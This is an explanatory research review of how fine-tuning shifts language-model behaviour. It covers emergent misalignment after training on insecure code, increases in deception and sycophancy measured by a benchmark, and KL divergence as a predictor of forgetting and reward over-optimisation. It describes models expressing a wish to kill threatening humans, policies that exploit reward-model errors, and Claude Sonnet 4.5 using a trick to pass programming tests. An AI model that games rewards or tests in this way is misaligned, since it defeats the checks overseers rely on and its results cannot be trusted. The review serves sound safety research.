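The size of a shift does not indicate which traits will change. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 on this scale, and more inclined to punish. The best predictor of these side effects was the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, which was given a description of the experiment but no results, had a correlation of about 0.35. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same traits had a correlation of only 0.42 with each other.

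### A return to the base model?

A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harm. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code mostly wears away that later training. On this view, the model's probabilities should move back towards those of the base model.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model fine-tuned on insecure code. The main example is a misaligned answer that expresses a wish to be able to kill humans who are dangerous to the model. The instruction-tuned model gave the answer's tokens lower and lower probability as the answer became more unethical. The base model and the insecure-code model gave them much higher probabilities, and their probability curves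 looked alike.

The next token after "I wish I could" showed the same pattern. The instruction-tuned model concentrated its probability on words such as "help" and "provide", while the other two models spread theirs more widely, including over "control" and "erase".

A misaligned model is expected to assign a misaligned answer high probability, so the base model's high probability is the more informative result. However, similar probabilities on one answer do not show that the two models behave alike. Giordani reports the same pattern on other data, but part of the resemblance could still come from a general spreading of probability, as in the models that Terry trained on sports teams.

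Giordani also compared the gradients from two datasets with identical insecure code. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example would change the weights. In one dataset, the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting the code, such as testing a security scanner, and training on that version does not cause emergent misalignment. The gradients were similar within each dataset and often unrelated or opposed between them. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing. If that average covers both datasets, any consistent difference between them will make their gradients look opposed. For example, gradients of 10 and 12 become −1 and +1 after subtracting their average of 11, although both would push the weights the same way.

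Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned and base models more broadly, scoring the harmlessness of their answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm. Question by question, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance, and the average scores usually differed too. This suggests that fine-tuning did not simply restore the base model, since the same questions would then have drawn harmful answers from both. Training the prior model on different narrow datasets also gave different scores for the same questions, so the prior model did not determine everything.

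Fine-tuned models do seem to move somewhat back towards the base model. Hunter and colleagues found changes that appeared whichever trait they targeted, and in Qwen3.5-9B these changes moved the model towards its base version. They look like a general effect of further training, in addition to the effects of the particular data.

It is less clear whether training on good data also causes misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as twelve of their harmful datasets, but with aligned answers, and the controls became hardly more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. Erosion of earlier training could explain why the highest-rated answers caused misalignment, but not why the lowest-rated answers caused more, since both sets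 answered the same questions.

### Detecting abrupt changes

Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot show whether misalignment grew gradually or appeared suddenly. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to look for sudden changes without choosing a behaviour in advance. The method compares output distributions at neighbouring values of a setting, which can be a number in the prompt, the sampling temperature or the checkpoint saved during training.

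1. Choose evenly spaced settings and sample responses at each one.
2. For a point between two settings, average the output distributions at the L settings just below it, and do the same for the L settings just above.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages, for example with total variation distance.
4. Repeat this for every point and look for peaks in the distance.

The model gives the exact probability of any sampled response at every setting, so the distance can be estimated without a judge. One of the measures Arnold and colleagues use is 0 if a perfect classifier could do no better than guess which side a response came from, and 1 if it could always tell.

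One test of the method used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with different integers in place of T. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the distance had a clear peak around 42. For the base models it was flat, which indicates that their responses did not change at the boundary. When the prompt was just the number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their vocabulary represents numbers below 2021 with one token and numbers from 2021 up with two. A peak can therefore come from a technical detail with no significance for behaviour.

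Checkpoints from the training of the Pythia models produced another kind of false alarm. On short prompts such as "I" and "You", the distance had sharp peaks near checkpoints 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Arnold and colleagues compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found that the outputs had changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to their previous state. Averaging with larger values of L removed most of this effect, but it also makes the method locate real changes less exactly.

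A peak can also occur without a sudden change. For small steps, the distance depends on the Fisher information, a standard measure of how fast a distribution changes with a setting. In the solvable model of steering, the Fisher information at strength α is the variance of M under the steered probabilities. In the example with "annoyed", "murderous" and "calm", the variance starts at 0.29, peaks at 0.73 when α is about 1.4 and falls to 0.07 at α = 4. The method would show a peak at about 1.4, although every probability changes smoothly.

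### Jumps that appear in the readout

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) argue in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that some apparent jumps occur only in the softmax, the last step, which converts logits to probabilities. They fine-tuned small models on ten sentences whose correct ending has a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". After each training step, they scored how far the correct word was ahead of its synonym, adjusting for the similarity between the model's vectors for the two words.

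In SmolLM-360M, the score for "longing" barely moved at first, then jumped by 0.69 at step 9. In that step, the gap between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009. The word vectors also hardly moved, and some jumps still occurred in Pythia-70M when LoRA kept its word vectors fixed. The researchers conclude that no underlying structure changed suddenly and that the jump comes entirely from the softmax.

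The evidence about the word vectors is reasonable, but the softmax can't explain a jump of that size. The probability of "longing" rose from about 50% to 95%, which requires its log-odds to rise by 2.9. A change of 0.009 in log-odds can move a probability by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the logits must have changed a lot during that step. The tracked gap didn't show this change because it is computed after rescaling all word vectors to the same length and compares only two words, while the probability depends on the actual logits of the whole vocabulary.

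The results also varied between models in ways the theory doesn't explain. With fixed word vectors, the sharp jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium but remained for all ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni first suspected a difference in how LLaMA produces its logits, but they checked and ruled it out.

A weaker version of their argument holds for any probability. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise by 1 at each checkpoint, from −4 to 4, its probability goes through 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who saved only every fourth checkpoint would see 2%, 50% and 98%, which looks like a sudden change. Counting only the most probable answer would give a jump from 0% to 100% even if every checkpoint were saved. Plotting the log-odds alongside the rate would show the steady rise in both cases. Arnold and colleagues' distances are also computed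 from probabilities, so a peak in them needs the same check.

### Scoring changes against headroom

Much of the research on emergent misalignment reports one number, the share of misaligned answers to a small set of questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those that belong to the subject of the training data. The score for each behaviour is the change in its rate divided by the headroom:

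Δ_b = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer counted now shows the behaviour. Incoherent answers don't count.

Dividing by headroom makes a rise from 80% to 90% equal to one from 0% to 50%. It does not make equal shifts in logits equal, as the effect of adding 2 to the log-odds shows:

| Rate before | Rate after | Rise in percentage points | Δ_b |
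|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.85 |

For a small logit shift δ, the score is roughly the starting rate times δ, so the same shift produces a larger score for behaviours that were already common. Deception rose in every model and was the largest change for nine of the thirteen training datasets, but it started at 46% to 70%. Domingues and colleagues warn that its scores need to be read with this high starting rate in mind, and they also publish the raw differences. Improvements are scored unevenly too, since a fall from 70% to zero scores −2.3 while a fall from 10% to zero scores −0.11.

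Eight models were fine-tuned on each of the thirteen datasets, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a very large effect, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, almost no effect, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on three capability tests fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA left a large part of the network unchanged, which may be why the misalignment rate only rose from 13.5% to 13.7% even though training had converged. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

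The usual single misalignment rate, based on the eight questions in the original research, correlated well with the average score across the 104 fine-tuned models (rank correlation 0.84). It was a much worse indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0% on the original questions but an average discrimination score of 0.18.

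## Distance from the original model as a predictor of forgetting and over-optimisation

Researchers have used KL divergence from the original model to predict two outcomes of fine-tuning. One is forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before training. The other is over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect reward first improves the model's responses and then makes them worse. This research contains the strongest claims that the size of a shift predicts an outcome.

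### Forgetting after supervised and reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on KL(old‖new), measured on the new task, whatever the training method. Such a rule would be useful because nobody can test whether a fine-tuned language model has kept every ability it had before.

*RL's Razor* compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and copies of a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Six benchmarks of unrelated skills, including MMLU and a programming test, measured how much the language models forgot. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had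 kept more of their old skills, and the gap was widest for mathematics.

The likely reason is the source of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated answers by other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics. In reinforcement learning, each model trained on its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to produce. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry questions. Training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used other models' answers and also made wrong ones less likely gave results similar to those of supervised fine-tuning.

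### The ParityMNIST experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs to compare possible predictors of forgetting than would be practical with a language model, so they used a three-layer network that classifies small images. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to tell even from odd, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

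Five labels are correct for every digit, so networks with perfect accuracy can have very different output distributions. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns 12% to each even label and 8% to each odd label. Moving all the probability to "0" gives a KL(new‖old) of ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats, while spreading it evenly over the five even labels gives only 0.5 nats. Both changes make the answer always correct.

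The experiment compared supervised training on several sets of labels with reinforcement learning, both with and without a KL penalty. One set labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", and another used two labels for even digits and two for odd digits. Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL, even though the methods forgot different amounts at the same accuracy. The table shows the share of variance in forgetting that a quadratic fit on each predictor explained.

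| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 96% |
| KL(new‖old) | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

All these quantities tend to grow as training continues, so the amount of training alone is unlikely to explain KL's advantage. Swapping the two distributions when computing KL made little difference.

The many runs determine the shape of the curve precisely, but only for one small network and one pair of tasks. Many of the runs are checkpoints from the same training process, so they are not independent. The two tasks also share the same ten outputs, so training the network to stop using eight of them for digits may directly make it less likely to use those eight for clothing. This could make KL an unusually good predictor here.

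In the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their measurements, noting that the curve's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that the remaining 29% is noise.

### Training labels that minimise KL

If a small KL protects old skills, then choosing training labels to keep KL small should reduce forgetting. In ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the best such labels. They kept the original network's relative probabilities among the correct labels and removed the wrong ones:

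q(y) = p(y) / (total probability of the correct labels), for each correct label y

Supervised training on labels drawn from q preserved more accuracy on the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning network matched that network's performance on both tasks. How much a network forgets under supervised training therefore depends on the distribution it is trained on, and supervised training does not inherently cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

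The test is less decisive about KL itself. In the network's original training, each digit's label was chosen at random from the five correct ones. Labels drawn from q are close to that, so this fine-tuning almost repeats the original training, and other theories would also predict little forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever perfect solution has the smallest KL(new‖old). This helps explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model, but not why a small KL on one task protects skills on another. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism for this protection. In principle, a model could change a great deal on chemistry questions and on nothing else, which would give it a large KL without any forgetting.

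### Later tests in language models

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL explained 27% of the variance in forgetting. Some of the difference from 71% may come from fitting a straight line instead of a curve, and from pooling models that might each follow their own curve.

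Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) challenge this link more directly in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new facts from either 5,000 invented news articles that changed existing facts or 3,226 biomedical texts. They measured KL per token on the training data and correlated it with forgetting on an instruction-following benchmark and a mathematics benchmark.

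| Training text | Model | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| News | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means models further from the original forgot less, the opposite of what the rule predicts. But Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that each correlation is based on only six points. With six points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of these is. The 95% confidence interval for −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to +0.47. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation for KL to predict.

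These results therefore neither support nor refute the rule. It remains unconfirmed for learning facts from documents, where some of the KL must come from the new facts themselves. The ParityMNIST data measure the relationship very precisely, but in a setting far from ordinary language-model training.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting point. Most training runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, but over 100 tokens that could add up to 30 nats, too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound on the change in output probabilities. The results support a general link between distance and forgetting, but no known theorem makes it necessary.

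*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) takes the view that KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and looks for part of the explanation inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It measured how much training on science questions damaged the model's circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. Supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster than reinforcement learning but damaged the original circuits more. The paper concludes only that this difference may help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

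### Penalising KL during fine-tuning

A KL penalty provides another test, since it should reduce forgetting if a smaller shift is what protects old skills. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to supervised fine-tuning, with the same weight of 0.1 for all four of their models. These are the results after training on the news articles:

| Model | Mathematics before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with penalty | New facts without penalty | New facts with penalty |
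|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 24% | 36% | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 24% | 28% | 41% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 15% | 16% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 70% | 35% | 31% |

The penalty prevented nearly all the loss in mathematics for Qwen2.5-3B, but that model also learned fewer of the new facts. In the other three models, the penalty made little difference to mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate worked much better than adding the penalty. It kept the mathematics score at 45%, and the model scored 36% on the new facts.

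*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) had more success when fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA. It combined a penalty with approximate replay, which mixes in text that stands in for the original training data. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the models learned the new task as well as with standard fine-tuning but forgot over seven times less on average. A weight of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but mildly reduced new learning.

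The penalty weights in the two papers may not be comparable, because their effect depends on how each method scales the penalty. Replay could also explain part of the difference, because it also trains the model on other kinds of text, while a penalty on the new documents limits how far the model moves on those documents.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, so its score can keep rising while the responses get worse.

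Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised responses against the smaller models.

They used two methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks its favourite. The KL of this procedure from ordinary sampling is

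KL(new‖old) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. With d = √KL, the true reward relative to the original model followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β describe the early gain and the later decline, and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, and acknowledge that the second formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

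For best-of-n, the true reward peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the reward is 1 standard deviation of the original model's scores.

| n | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
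| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

True reward peaks at a KL of 4 nats and changes little nearby. Any n from about 40 to 670 gives a true reward within 3% of the maximum. At 16 nats, four times the KL at the peak, there would be no gain left.

For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or 20 nats. A shift of 10 nats would then be well past the peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

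Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall on its own. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, selecting responses by score gives

expected gain in true reward = gain in score × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

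The same kind of curve appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline in GPT-4's preference for them.

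### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best KL depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons and limited to a KL of K can then gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

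Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit follows from an inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The second limit arises because the comparisons contain information about at most 2M responses.

Increasing the KL budget beyond roughly ln(2pM) cannot raise this limit on the true reward. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The theorem bounds the best possible gain, but not how far the reward falls if optimisation continues.

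Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. When the preferences contained no noise, a curve in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the peak reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M explained almost as much (99.0%, compared with 99.2%), so these data don't settle the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a language model, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

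### What a KL penalty cannot prevent

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty could therefore keep a model from moving past the point where the true reward peaked, but it did not raise that peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

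A KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then obtain an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero, with no improvement in true quality.

For example, suppose a worthless response receives a score of t, and training raises its probability to 10/t. This adds about 10 to the average score whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how rare the response was before:

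| Score t | New probability | KL if it was 1/t³ before | KL if it was e^(−t) before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence needed for the same gain in average score falls towards zero in the third column (heavy tail) but stays near 10 nats in the last column (light tail). Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty works, in the sense that weakening it lets the best policy reach any level of true quality.

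Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the results mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring for the two models tested, but the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. The theorem also shows only that harmful low-KL policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both score and KL.

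Capping the reward prevents unlimited scores, but a model can still earn the maximum by cheating. For example, a model that passes a set of programming tests may get a reward of 1 whether it solves the problem honestly or uses a trick like the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to sum evenly spaced lists.

### Broad outcomes and single behaviours

KL measures how far the output distribution has moved, regardless of direction. This makes it a suitable predictor of forgetting, which researchers usually measure as an average over many skills. Earlier training has already made the model good at those skills, so most changes not intended to improve them lower the average.

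KL on the new task predicts the loss of individual skills less well, because each fine-tuned model has a single KL but can lose some skills and keep others. After Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the news articles, its accuracy in mathematics fell by half, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by only 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 47% to 54%. The largest losses were generally in skills the models had gained after pretraining, so knowing a model's training history helps to predict what it will forget.

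KL can predict the true reward because the training method and the reward model largely fix the direction in which the model changes, so KL measures how far it has moved in that direction. A different method gives a different curve of true reward against KL, so the same KL may correspond to a different reward.

A named behaviour such as blackmail usually has neither advantage. The square-root relation implies that if the behaviour occurs in 20% of responses, a small shift with a KL of 0.02 nats over whole responses could raise or lower its rate by about 8 percentage points, or leave it unchanged.

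Even over-optimisation is hard to predict for a single prompt, because the true reward rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a true reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored higher but which had a true reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the true reward rose to 0.55.
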